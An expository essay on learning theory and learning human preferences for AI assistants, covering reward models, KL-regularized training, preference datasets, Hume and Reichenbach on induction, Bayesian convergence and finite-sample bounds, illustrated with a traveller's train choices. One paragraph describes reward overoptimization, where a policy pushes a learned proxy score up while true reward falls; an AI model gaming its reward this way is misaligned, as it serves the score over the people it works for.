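# Induction from finite data and the learning of human preferences

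## Preferences as something to be learned from examples

Induction is the inference of a general rule, or of unseen cases, from observed cases. Learning theory, a field between statistics and computer science, studies mathematically how far the inferred rule can be from the truth, given the number of examples and some assumptions about where they came from. Developers of AI assistants now use induction to learn what people want. They show people pairs of answers to the same request, record which answer each person prefers, fit a model to these records, and train the assistant to produce answers that the model scores highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), generalizes from tens or hundreds of thousands of judgements to the whole range of things people may ask of an assistant.

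Learning theory offers two kinds of guarantee about such an inference. An *asymptotic guarantee*, or consistency, is a proof that error goes to zero as the number of examples goes to infinity. A *finite-sample guarantee* bounds the error at a stated number of examples, with a stated probability. Human judgements cost money and are limited in number, so it matters which guarantee a method has.

### A traveller and three rules

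Suppose a booking app offers a traveller, Mara, pairs of train journeys and records which she takes. So far it has three records.

| | Mara took | Mara turned down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £30, 3 hours, direct | £45, 2 hours, 1 change |
| 2 | £20, 4 hours, 1 change | £40, 3 hours, 1 change |
| 3 | £25, 2 hours, direct | £35, 3 hours, 2 changes |

An app has three records of a traveller choosing between trains, and three different rules fit all of them. She may always take the cheaper train (the price rule). She may take the one with fewer changes and use price only to break ties (the changes rule). Or she may count each hour as £10 and take the train with the lower total (the trade-off rule). The app must now book for her, choosing between a £20 train that takes six hours with two changes and a £50 direct train that takes two hours. Under the price rule she would want the slow train, and under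 the other two she would want the fast one. It is easy to construct another pair on which those two rules disagree. But even a thousand more records would not show which rule she follows if the app offered her only pairs on which the rules agree.

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) illustrate the same problem with a graph in *Statistical Learning Theory*. A handful of points lie almost on a straight line. An elaborate curve passes through every point, while the line misses some by a little, and the two differ greatly elsewhere. A physicist would choose the line and attribute the misses to measurement error. That may well be wise, but it relies on a preference for straight lines that the physicist did not get from the points.

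### Two guarantees, stated exactly

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, teach the vocabulary with a newcomer to a Pacific island who must learn which papayas taste good. Mara's trains will do as well. The *sample* is the list of records (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where xᵢ is the pair on offer and yᵢ the journey she took. The *hypothesis class* H is the set of candidate rules from which the method picks, here three of them, and the designer fixes it before seeing the data. The *loss* ℓ is the cost of one prediction: 0 if the rule names the journey she takes, 1 if it names the other. Averaging the loss over the sample gives the *sample error*, and averaging it over all the cases that might come up gives the *expected error*:

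L̂(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h, xᵢ, yᵢ)

L(h) = E[ℓ(h, x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from D

D is the probability distribution that generates pairs and choices. The app can compute L̂, which is zero for all three rules, but it cannot compute L because it does not know D. L depends on which pairs Mara meets as well as on how she chooses. Suppose she follows the trade-off rule, and one in five of the pairs she meets offers a cheap, slow train and an expensive, fast one, like the new case, while the rules agree on the rest. The price rule then has an expected error of 0.2. If the railway withdraws its slow trains, the error falls to zero, even though neither Mara nor the rule has changed.

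The assumption that connects L̂ to L is that each record comes independently from the same fixed D that will generate the future cases. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf call the independence part rather strong, and give drug discovery as a field that violates it, since chemists test compounds they have already selected as promising. An app that offers Mara only journeys it predicts she will like would violate it in the same way.

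People make mistakes and choose differently on different days. If Mara takes the better train nine times in ten, even a predictor with perfect knowledge of her will be wrong one time in ten. A guarantee can therefore only be that the error above some benchmark will shrink. L\* denotes the lowest expected error of any rule in H, and hₙ denotes the rule that the method returns after n examples.

| | Asymptotic guarantee | Finite-sample guarantee |
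|---|---|---|
| What it promises | For every ε > 0, P(L(hₙ) − L\* > ε) → 0 as n → ∞ | For every n ≥ m(ε, δ), P(L(hₙ) − L\* ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ |
| Examples needed for a given ε and δ | Some number that may depend on D, which nobody knows | m(ε, δ), the same number for every D |

The probability in both columns is over the draw of the sample, since an unlucky run of journeys can mislead any method. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the guarantee in the right-hand column means that at least 99 samples in 100 will lead to a rule that errs on at most five more pairs per hundred than the best rule in H. The smallest function m for which the guarantee holds is the *sample complexity* of the class. Neither guarantee limits the size of L\* itself. If Mara cares about window seats and no rule in H takes them into account, L\* stays high however long the app keeps records, a problem statisticians call *misspecification*.

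### From judgements to a reward function

Each of Mara's three rules amounts to a *reward function*, which gives every outcome a number showing how much a person prefers it. For the price rule the number is minus the fare, and for the trade-off rule it is minus the fare and minus £10 for every hour. Developers mostly don't ask people for these numbers directly, but for *pairwise comparisons*, which record which of two options a person preferred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that people often find comparing easier than scoring, and do it more reliably. Lambert (2025) adds in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer only has to be better than the other, not correct.

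To get from comparisons back to numbers one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each option i a positive strength pᵢ and sets the probability that a person prefers i to j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). With pᵢ written as e to the power rᵢ, this becomes

P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The difference rᵢ − rⱼ in true reward is the *margin*. At a margin of 0, both options are equally likely to be chosen. The better option is chosen 73% of the time at a margin of 1, 88% at 2, and 95% at 3. If the trade-off rule is expressed in units of £10, the two journeys in Mara's new case have rewards of −8 and −7, so she takes the fast train with probability 0.73. Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, because the formula uses only differences. Doubling every reward keeps the ranking the same but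 raises the margin to 2, so Mara chooses the better option more reliably. The scale of a Bradley–Terry reward therefore reflects how noisy the choices are.

*From Approximation to Emergence* says explicitly that the Bradley-Terry model does not claim human values are literally single numbers linked to choices by a logistic curve. Statisticians developed the model for contests between players, and Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, ask why it should carry over to language models, where annotators make only sparse comparisons among a limited number of responses. A chess league can estimate one number per player because its players meet repeatedly, but a new response from an assistant has usually not been compared with any other.

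Developers get round this by fitting a function instead of a list. A *reward model* r̂ takes any request and response and returns an estimated reward, so what it absorbs from one comparison affects its scores for responses that no one has compared. Lambert describes the standard construction: take a language model, add a small linear layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. For each comparison this means minimizing

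−ln σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when the rejected one leads by 2. The calculation is logistic regression on differences in reward, a method much older than language models.

The reward model then stands in for the people. A *policy* π is a rule that gives, for each request, the probability of every possible response; an assistant is a policy. Training adjusts it to raise the average of r̂ while holding it near its starting point π₀:

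maximize E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term uses the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In the form that *Definitions*, an appendix to Lambert's book, gives it,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Suppose the app recommends the slow train 90% of the time before training and 50% of the time after. The divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.51, while that of the old from the new is 0.37. This asymmetry is one reason why Lambert, in *Q&A 2*, a lecture for the accompanying course, took back an earlier description of KL as a distance. If the new policy can give a response to which the old one assigned probability zero, the divergence of the new from the old is infinite. The constant β determines how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

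### Who makes the comparisons, and how many there are

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, document one of the largest recent open collections of human comparisons. They took real requests from public logs of chatbot use, had two different language models answer each one, and asked three to five annotators to compare each pair of responses. Each annotator chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to the reverse, or rejected both responses, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The researchers kept the three grades that agreed best for each pair, discarded the pair if those grades were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions took part. The dataset contains 40,476 comparisons, up from 9,125 in its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference.

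Training sets usually pool several such collections. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs, and *RightDiff* (2026) reports a pool of about 109,000. The components listed in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) range from 6,926 pairs to 340,025. A typical figure today is thus around a hundred thousand pairs, but not all of these are human judgements. GPT-4 labelled the largest component on that last list, UltraFeedback. Part of the *RightDiff* pool pairs computer programs with copies that had bugs deliberately added, so nobody had to judge which was better. For *Nemotron-Cascade*, the developers made extra pairs by having a strong model write bad answers and a weaker one write good answers.

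The number of comparisons in a dataset is also a poor guide to its quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares popular datasets by the benchmark scores of the reward models they produce. Two of these datasets contain votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots. The one with 55,000 in its name averages 62.5, and the one with 100,000 averages 61.7. The theory of reward estimation makes precise how the number of comparisons an estimate needs depends on other factors.

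### Why preferences are a hard case

Comparisons are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and calls the resulting data sparse relative to the complexity of what they represent. Comparisons are also noisy, and the amount of noise is hard to measure. Wang and colleagues report an agreement between annotators of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, but they measured it after removing outlying grades and the most disputed pairs, and they attribute it partly to that filtering. The figure therefore describes agreement on the remaining comparisons rather than among people in general. Collecting more comparisons averages out random errors, but it only gives a more precise estimate of a bias that most annotators share, such as a preference for long answers.

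The sample can also differ from the cases it is used for. The responses in HelpSteer3-Preference came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, yet *RightDiff*, published in November 2026, still trains on them. Even without such a delay, the assumption of one fixed distribution fails because training is meant to make the policy answer differently from the models whose answers people judged. Lambert reports that practitioners strongly prefer comparisons of responses from the current family of models, which means collecting new comparisons as the model changes.

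Preferences differ most from papayas in that the learned function becomes a target. Someone who only consults a rule about Mara encounters its errors at their average rate, which L(h) measures. But an app that uses the price rule as its reward and searches ten thousand journeys for the highest score will find the £6 ticket that takes fourteen hours and five changes, a case so rare that it hardly affects the expected error. Pushed far enough, such a search lowers the true reward while the score keeps rising, which is known as overoptimization. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on inferring from behaviour a utility function for an AI to maximize, sets these problems aside by assuming unlimited data and computing power. It acknowledges that this assumption hides some difficulties, since a system may act on the function before the estimate has converged, and changed circumstances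 may make the function invalid.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether preferences are the right target at all. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values as they need them, that some values have no common measure, and that a reward function therefore leaves out much of what matters even to a single person. Mara, for example, may have no rate of exchange between pounds and hours until she has to make a choice in the app. The paper proposes that AI systems instead meet standards suited to their social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. The objection to preferences is serious, and no number of comparisons could answer it. But people must still judge, case by case, whether an assistant has met the standards of its role, and a developer must infer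 from those judgements how people would judge the next million conversations.

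## What convergence in the limit says about a finite sample

In 1739 David Hume asked what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents his argument as a dilemma. Someone who expects the next loaf of bread to nourish because earlier loaves did assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot establish this assumption, because we can suppose without contradiction that the next loaf will be poisonous. Experience cannot establish it either, because every argument from experience already relies on it. An app that has recorded Mara taking the direct train a hundred times relies on the same assumption if it predicts that she will take it again.

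### Reichenbach's defence and its rivals

Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument and in 1938 offered a weaker defence of induction, which does not depend on induction succeeding. Suppose an event has occurred m times in n observations. Under the *straight rule*, one posits that its long-run frequency is close to m/n. If the frequency has a limit, a person who keeps applying the rule will eventually get, and stay, as close to it as they like. If there is no limit, no method can find one. Reichenbach compared a person using the rule to a physician who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could.

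In the case of induction, however, plenty of other things could. Say Mara has taken the direct train on 70 of 100 occasions. The straight rule posits 0.70. A rival rule first adds 1,000 imaginary choices, in 200 of which she takes the direct train, and posits (m + 200)/(n + 1,000). If she goes on choosing the direct train 70% of the time, the two rules give these figures:

| Records | Straight rule | Rule with 1,000 imaginary choices |
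|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.700 | 0.245 |
| 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.450 |
| 10,000 | 0.700 | 0.655 |
| 100,000 | 0.700 | 0.695 |

The gap is 500/(n + 1,000), which tends to zero, so the rival converges to the same limit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, adding to m/n any term that shrinks to zero as n grows produces such a rival. Even a rule that posits 0.2 up to the ten-millionth record and m/n from then on converges to the same limit, because a limit does not depend on any finite number of terms. For every sample size and every number between 0 and 1, some rule posits that number at that size and still converges, and Reichenbach's argument supports all these rules equally.

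Reichenbach saw the problem and preferred the straight rule because it is the easiest to handle and carries the smallest risk. Ease of handling is a matter of convenience, and the claim about risk depends on how large the error is after n observations, which his premises do not establish. He assumed only that the frequency has a limit, so Mara could choose the direct train 70% of the time for a million records and then drift to 20%. Wesley Salmon and Laurence BonJour objected that people make and use inductions in the short run, where the defence places almost no constraint on what they may posit. If Mara's choices were independent draws with a fixed probability, a finite-sample bound would limit how far 70 in 100 is likely to be from that probability, but this is a much stronger assumption about her.

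### Bayesian learners who agree in the end

The rule with imaginary choices follows from standard Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the hypotheses. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the results to add up to one. With one particular prior over Mara's long-run frequency (a beta distribution with parameters 200 and 800), this procedure gives exactly (m + 200)/(n + 1,000). A learner who starts by treating all frequencies as equally probable gets (m + 1)/(n + 2), which is almost the straight rule. Bayesians have often answered the complaint that priors are arbitrary by citing theorems showing that, with enough data, the differences priors make to the conclusions disappear.

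Joseph Doob proved one such convergence theorem in 1953. In the version given in *Deceptive Credences* (2020), the learner's probability for any hypothesis converges to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of data sequences to which the learner's own prior gives probability zero. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962) showed that if two learners give probability zero to exactly the same events, each is certain that their forecasts will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event will tend to zero. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir later proved counterparts of both results for hypotheses in a formal language that includes arithmetic, provided that unlimited observations would distinguish any two possible worlds. These theorems assume *countable additivity*, the requirement that the probability that one of an infinite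 list of mutually exclusive events occurs equal the sum of their separate probabilities.

*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* uses the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins to explain how scientists with rival opinions can settle their disputes by collecting evidence. But the theorem puts no limit on how much evidence they might need. The two learners who disagree about Mara satisfy its conditions, yet their forecasts come within 0.01 of each other only after about 49,000 records. That is 67 years of records at two journeys a day, and more than the 40,476 comparisons in all of HelpSteer3-Preference. A learner whose prior was worth a million imaginary choices would also satisfy the conditions, but would need 49 million records.

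Convergence can also fail outright. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) recounts results that David Freedman proved in the 1960s about learning the chances of a repeatable process. If the process has finitely many possible outcomes, a Bayesian learner converges to the true chances exactly when its prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. With infinitely many outcomes, that condition is not enough. For any two hypotheses, there is a prior that gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the first but leads the learner to become nearly certain of the second when the first is true. Mara's choice between two trains is a finite case, but learning the chances of every reply a person might write, with no limit on length, is closer to the infinite one.

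Belot's own criticism concerns Doob's exception of probability zero. Suppose the app writes 1 when Mara takes the direct train and 0 when she does not, and a Bayesian learner must judge whether the sequence will eventually repeat the same block for ever. Every finite record is compatible with both answers. Belot calls a learner open-minded if, after any finite record, some continuation would raise its probability for "repeats" to at least one half and another would lower it below one half. Alternating such continuations produces a sequence on which the learner changes its answer infinitely often.

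By a topological standard, these sequences are typical. For any k, every finite record has a continuation that makes the learner change its answer at least k times, and later data cannot undo those changes. The sequences that produce at least k changes therefore form an open, dense set, and the sequences that do so for every k form a set that counts as large. So the learner fails on typical sequences, yet by Doob's theorem it must be certain in advance that it will not meet one. Belot calls this orgulity, an old word for pride.

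A Bayesian can reply that this is the wrong standard of size. *Pride and Probability* (2024) stresses that Belot's notion of typicality is topological rather than probabilistic. The two can conflict, because some sets of points on a line are topologically large but have total length zero. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, replies that Bayesians who give up countable additivity escape the argument, since they can assign some probability to failing to converge. *Deceptive Credences* counters that the supposedly modest opinions this permits are deceptive. Whoever is right about rationality, the learner's certainty that it will converge follows from the axioms of probability. It would have been just as certain before seeing any records, so its certainty is no evidence that its present forecast is good.

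### Converging without knowing it

Belot's construction would defeat any method for answering the question about repetition, Bayesian or not. A method that is eventually right about every repeating sequence must at some point answer "repeats" when shown one. A non-repeating continuation will then force it to change its answer, and this alternation can continue forever. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold founded a branch of learning theory that studies which questions have a reliable method. A learner identifies the truth *in the limit* if, on every data sequence that the background assumptions allow, it eventually reaches the right answer and keeps it.

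The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), last revised in June 2026, introduces convergence in the limit with an ornithologist who inspects ravens one at a time. If she conjectures that all ravens are black until she meets one that is not, she will settle on the truth whatever she observes. A sceptic who asserts only what the observations logically entail will never give the right answer if all ravens are black. In that case, though, the ornithologist can never know that she has settled on the truth, which the article describes with William James's phrase "no bell tolls".

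Hypotheses that no finite record can refute are sometimes learnable too. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. A hundred white swans and fifty black ones are compatible with both. An observer can still settle on the right answer by switching answers whenever more than 70% of the swans so far have the other colour, because the exceptions eventually run out. In general, a reliable method exists if and only if each possible answer can be split into a finite or countable list of refutable hypotheses, such as "at most one swan is black", "at most two swans are black" and so on. "The sequence never settles into repetition" cannot be split in this way. Preference data resemble the swans more than the ravens, because people make mistakes, so a single odd choice does not refute a hypothesis about their preferences.

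Salmon's complaint about the short run also applies here, and learning theorists answer it by requiring the learner to converge with as few changes of mind as possible. Suppose Mara either always takes the direct train, or takes it up to some record t and the slow train from then on. (This is a version of Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue" emeralds, which are green if examined before a certain time and otherwise blue.) She has taken the direct train three times. A learner that conjectures "always direct" will change its mind at most once, on the day she takes the slow train. A learner that conjectures she will switch on the fourth journey may have to change to "always direct" when she does not, and then change again if she switches on the fiftieth. Requiring the fewest changes in the worst case therefore rules out every conjecture of a future switch.

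This improves on Reichenbach because it gives a reason to prefer one conjecture now. But it limits only how many times a learner changes its mind, not when. The better learner's one allowed change may come at record 50 or at record 50 million, and its conjecture is false until then. The result also depends on which alternatives are considered. Schulte and Chart have both described variants of Goodman's puzzle in which the same kind of analysis favours projecting "grue".

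### Convergence at any speed, however slow

The asymptotic guarantee of statistical learning theory starts from stronger premises, since it takes the records to be independent draws from one fixed distribution D. Some classification methods satisfy it for every D: their expected error tends to the lowest that any rule whatever could achieve. One might hope that such a method also has a guaranteed speed, even a modest one. Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, proved that none does. Choose any method and any sequence of positive numbers aₙ that tends to zero. There is a distribution on which the method's error exceeds the lowest possible error by more than aₙ for infinitely many n. A later version of the theorem covers every n. If the numbers never increase and a₁ ≤ 1/16, there is a distribution for which a perfect rule exists and yet

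E[L(hₙ)] ≥ aₙ for every n

If aₙ = 1 / (16 · (1 + log₁₀(1 + log₁₀ n))), then for every method there is some distribution on which its error rate is at least 1/32 after a billion examples and at least 1/48 after 10⁹⁹ examples.

The proof uses a person whose preferences have no pattern. Number the kinds of request 1, 2, 3 and so on, from most to least common, and let pᵢ be the probability that the next request is of kind i. For each kind, toss a coin once to decide which of two styles of answer this person prefers. A record of kind 7 then shows the preference for kind 7 and nothing about any other kind. No method does better than guessing on a kind missing from the sample, so every method's expected error is at least half the probability that the next request is of a new kind. A sample of n records contains at most n kinds, so the probability of a new kind is at least pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …, and one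 can choose the pᵢ so that this sum shrinks as slowly as one likes. The last step, which takes some calculation, shows that a single set of coin tosses works for all n at once.

In a simpler variant with ten million equally common kinds and 100,000 records, the expected error is at least ½(1 − 10⁻⁷)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.495. A method that memorizes the preferred style for each kind still converges to zero error, because every kind turns up eventually. To keep the error high, the number of kinds has to increase as the sample grows. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) distinguish lower bounds of this type, where the bad distribution changes with the sample size, from the slow-rate theorem, where one distribution stays bad as the sample grows.

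One can fairly object that nobody's preferences are like this, since someone who likes short answers to questions about cooking probably likes them for questions about gardening too. But that is an assumption about people, and any guarantee of speed needs an assumption of this kind. In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke and Moran (2026) show what one gains by measuring error against the best rule in a hypothesis class H instead of the best rule of all. For classes with more than one rule, they find just four possibilities for the best achievable rate.

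| Best rate for the excess error | Example of H |
|---|---|
| e⁻ⁿ | Mara's three rules, or any finite class |
| As close to e⁻ⁿ as one likes, but not quite | "Takes the slower train if it saves at least k pounds", with k a whole number |
| Faster than 1/√n, but by no fixed factor | The same rule, with k any real number |
| Arbitrarily slow | Every assignment of preferences to infinitely many kinds of request |

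The two classes of threshold rule differ in how long one can keep asking questions whose answers H leaves open. If thresholds can be any real number, one can always ask about another saving, halfway between the largest Mara has refused and the smallest she has accepted. If they must be whole pounds, only finitely many thresholds remain once she has accepted some saving.

Even the fastest of these rates is an asymptotic guarantee, because its constants depend on the unknown D. Suppose Mara follows the changes rule without error, and it disagrees with the price rule on a fraction p of the pairs she meets. An app that keeps to the price rule until a record refutes it has an expected error of p(1 − p)ⁿ, which falls exponentially for every p. The error drops to three in a million after about 50 records if p is 0.2, but takes about 5,800 if p is 0.001. A developer who knows only that the rate is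 exponential cannot tell how many records the app needs.

### Solomonoff's bound on total error

Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of induction by computer programs in the 1960s, found an assumption so weak that it seems to exclude almost nothing, and from which a bound with a number in it nevertheless follows. He assumed that some computer program can calculate the true probabilities. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, gives the result for sequences of zeros and ones. Let μ be the true process, which fixes the probability of each bit given the bits before it. Now feed a universal computer a program made of random coin tosses, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with the string x. A program of ℓ bits contributes 2^(−ℓ) to this probability, so short programs count for most. The predictor's probability for the next bit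 b is M(xb)/M(x). If K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, then

Σₜ E[(M(0 | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − μ(0 | x₁…xₜ₋₁))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) + constant

where the sum runs over all predictions, without end.

The program for μ contributes to M, so M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x), up to a constant factor. Hence ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant, however long x is. The expected value of this logarithm is the KL divergence of μ from M over the whole string, which equals the sum of the expected divergences at each bit. The divergence at a single bit is at least twice the squared difference between the probabilities μ and M assign, so dividing by two gives the bound.

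Suppose the shortest program for Mara's choices is 1,000 bits long, about as much as 125 characters of text. Ignoring the constant, the total squared error over infinitely many predictions is at most 346.6. If the predictor made an error of the same size each time, it would reach this limit after the following number of predictions.

| Error in each predicted probability | Predictions before the allowance runs out |
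|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,386 |
| 0.1 | 34,657 |
| 0.05 | 138,629 |

So the bound permits an error of five percentage points in every one of the first 100,000 predictions. For a process without randomness, the logarithm in the derivation gives a tighter limit. Each time the predictor gives probability ½ to a bit that was certain to come, it uses up ln 2 of a total of 1,000 ln 2, so it can do this at most 1,000 times. That many may be unavoidable, because the program may consist mostly of a stored list of random bits, which nobody can predict before they appear.

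The errors need not come early either. A million zeros followed by ones forever has a very short program, but after the millionth zero the predictor will be almost sure that the next bit is another zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) notes that for a process without randomness, the probability the predictor withholds from the correct bit is below 1/t at all but a vanishing fraction of steps t, but a late error like this one can fall within that fraction. For a complex process, the bound may rule out nothing. If the shortest program is a million bits long, the bound on total squared error is about 346,600, but the total over 100,000 predictions cannot exceed 100,000 anyway. No general procedure can find the length of the shortest program, so a developer has no general way to tell which case applies.

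### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language, and so does M. Putting an interpreter in front of a program lets it run in another language, and adds the same number of bits to every program. These extra bits make no difference in the limit, because the allowance is still finite, but they can matter more than everything else when the sample is finite. An interpreter of 10,000 bytes (80,000 bits) can add as much as 27,700 to the allowance, which is eighty times the original allowance for the 1,000-bit process.

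One can even get any prediction one wants by choosing the language. Suppose Mara's record so far is the string x, and the desired prediction is that the next bit will be 1. Take a computer that prints x, then 1, then zeros for ever, unless its program begins with a hundred ones, in which case it skips them and runs the rest as an ordinary computer would. This machine can still run every ordinary program if 100 bits are added to each, so Solomonoff's theorem applies to it with an allowance only 34.7 larger. But a program made of random coin tosses begins with a hundred ones so rarely that, after x, the machine's predictor gives the next 1 a probability of practically 100%. The choice of language has the same role here as the imaginary choices in the rival to Reichenbach's rule. The theorem doesn't define a "natural" language, though one can reasonably insist on one and call this machine perverse.

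Nobody can run the predictor. Hutter shows that programs can approach M from below but cannot calculate it to a known accuracy, and that no predictor they can calculate to a known accuracy succeeds on all computable processes, as M does. A developer has to use an approximation, and would need a separate proof that the bound still holds for it.

### What a set of preference judgements can borrow

A developer with 100,000 comparisons can use these results to tell which errors further comparisons would remove, but not which method to use today. A rule that always posits 0.65 for Mara is inconsistent. If the truth is 0.70, the rule will always be off by 0.05, but after 100 records it is still much closer than the consistent rule that posits 0.245. Inconsistency is no reason to avoid the constant rule if the developer can collect only 100 records.

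Some errors remain however much data of the same kind the learner gets. Belot gives the example of a coin that lands one way two thirds of the time. The learner has to work out from the tosses which way the coin is biased and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses can reveal the bias but not the denomination. Similarly, records of pairs on which Mara's three rules agree can't show which rule is hers, and a different kind of evidence would help. Clark Glymour reached a similar conclusion about the organization of the mind. He argued that no amount of stimulus-and-response data could distinguish some possible structures, then examined to what extent richer kinds of data could.

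The developer also cannot use Reichenbach's reason for acting on the current estimate. He compared induction to casting a net in unexplored sea, where a fisherman who does not try is certain to catch nothing. Marc Lange replied that this assumes trying has no downside. A company that trains an assistant on an early estimate of what people want imposes that estimate's errors on everyone who uses the assistant, and it has alternatives, such as collecting more comparisons first or restricting what the assistant does. To weigh these options, the company needs to know how large the error may be at 100,000 comparisons, which requires assumptions strong enough to exclude the person whose preferences are coin tosses.

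## Finite-sample bounds and the conditions they rest on

Suppose a developer writes down a rule for predicting Mara's choices before seeing any records, then checks it against 100 of them and counts ten mistakes. The rule's expected error is probably near 10%, and an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far above that it is likely to be. It assumes that the records are independent draws from one distribution D and that every loss lies between 0 and 1. For a rule h fixed in advance,

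P(L(h) − L̂(h) > ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

To prove it, let Zᵢ be L(h) minus the loss on record i. Zᵢ averages zero and its values span an interval of length at most 1, so for any s, the average of e^(sZᵢ) is at most e^(s²/8). Because the records are independent, these averages multiply, so the average of e^(s(Z₁ + … + Zₙ)) is at most e^(ns²/8). A positive quantity exceeds t times its average with probability at most 1/t. The sum Z₁ + … + Zₙ therefore exceeds nε with probability at most e^(ns²/8 − snε). This bound is smallest when s = 4ε.

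Setting the right-hand side of the inequality equal to δ and solving for ε gives a gap of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). At 95% confidence, the gap is 0.12 for 100 records, so the developer can say the rule errs at most 22% of the time. For 10,000 records, the gap is 0.012.

### From one rule to many

A learning method picks its rule after seeing which ones did well on the sample, and the best of many rules may have done well only by chance. Suppose 1,024 rules each predict ten of Mara's choices by tossing a coin. Each rule has one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%. That rule would have a sample error of zero but an expected error of one half.

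The *union bound* deals with luck by adding it up, since the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If H contains |H| rules, the probability that any of them has a gap above ε is at most |H| · e^(−2nε²). So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H satisfies

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The inequality covers all the rules at once, so it holds for whichever one the method picks, however it picks it. These are the gaps at 95% confidence:

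| Number of rules | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed in advance | 0.012 | 0.0039 | 0.0012 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.0045 | 0.0014 |
| 2^1000 | 0.19 | 0.059 | 0.019 |
| 2^16,000,000,000 | 745 | 235 | 74 |

The bound depends on |H| only through its logarithm, so it is still usable with 2^1000 rules, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The last row is for a neural network with a billion weights of 16 bits each, which is small by current standards. Its gap of 235 is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 1. Learning theorists call such a bound *vacuous*. It would take 5.5 billion comparisons to bring the gap below 1, and 550 billion to bring it down to 0.1.

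If every rule's sample error is within ε/2 of its expected error, the rule with the lowest sample error is within ε of the best in H. Applying the union bound in both directions gives a sample complexity: 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² records are enough. For Mara's three rules, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 5,118 records. If one of the three rules were known never to err, 112 records would be enough, because a rule with an expected error above ε has a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ of making no errors on n records.

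One can also divide δ among the rules in unequal shares P(h), provided the shares are fixed before seeing the data and add up to no more than 1. In the union bound, ln(1/P(h)) then replaces ln|H|. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) starts from this bound. If short descriptions get larger shares, as in Solomonoff's predictor, a rule with a 1,000-bit description has a gap of about 0.19 at 10,000 records, no matter how many other rules H contains. Even a network with a billion weights can get a useful bound if the trained network has a short description.

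### Counting behaviours instead of rules

A bound that counts every rule can be looser than necessary, because many rules make identical predictions on any given sample. Take the rules "Mara accepts the slower train if it saves at least k pounds", with k any real number. There are infinitely many, but on a sample with n different savings they produce only n + 1 patterns of predictions. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis used this observation to define a measure of size. The *VC dimension* of H is the largest number of cases on which the rules in H can produce every possible pattern. The threshold rules have VC dimension 1, because some predict that Mara accepts a saving of £5 and others that she refuses it, but none predicts that she accepts £5 and refuses £10. A class of dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d patterns on n cases (for n ≥ d), and the gap shrinks at least as fast as √(d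 ln(n/d)/n).

A class with infinite VC dimension has no sample complexity that holds for every D. This follows from the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state for yes-or-no predictions. For any learning method and any sample size n, if there are at least 2n possible cases, there is a distribution for which some rule is perfect, but the method has at least a 1/7 probability of returning a rule with an expected error of at least 1/8.

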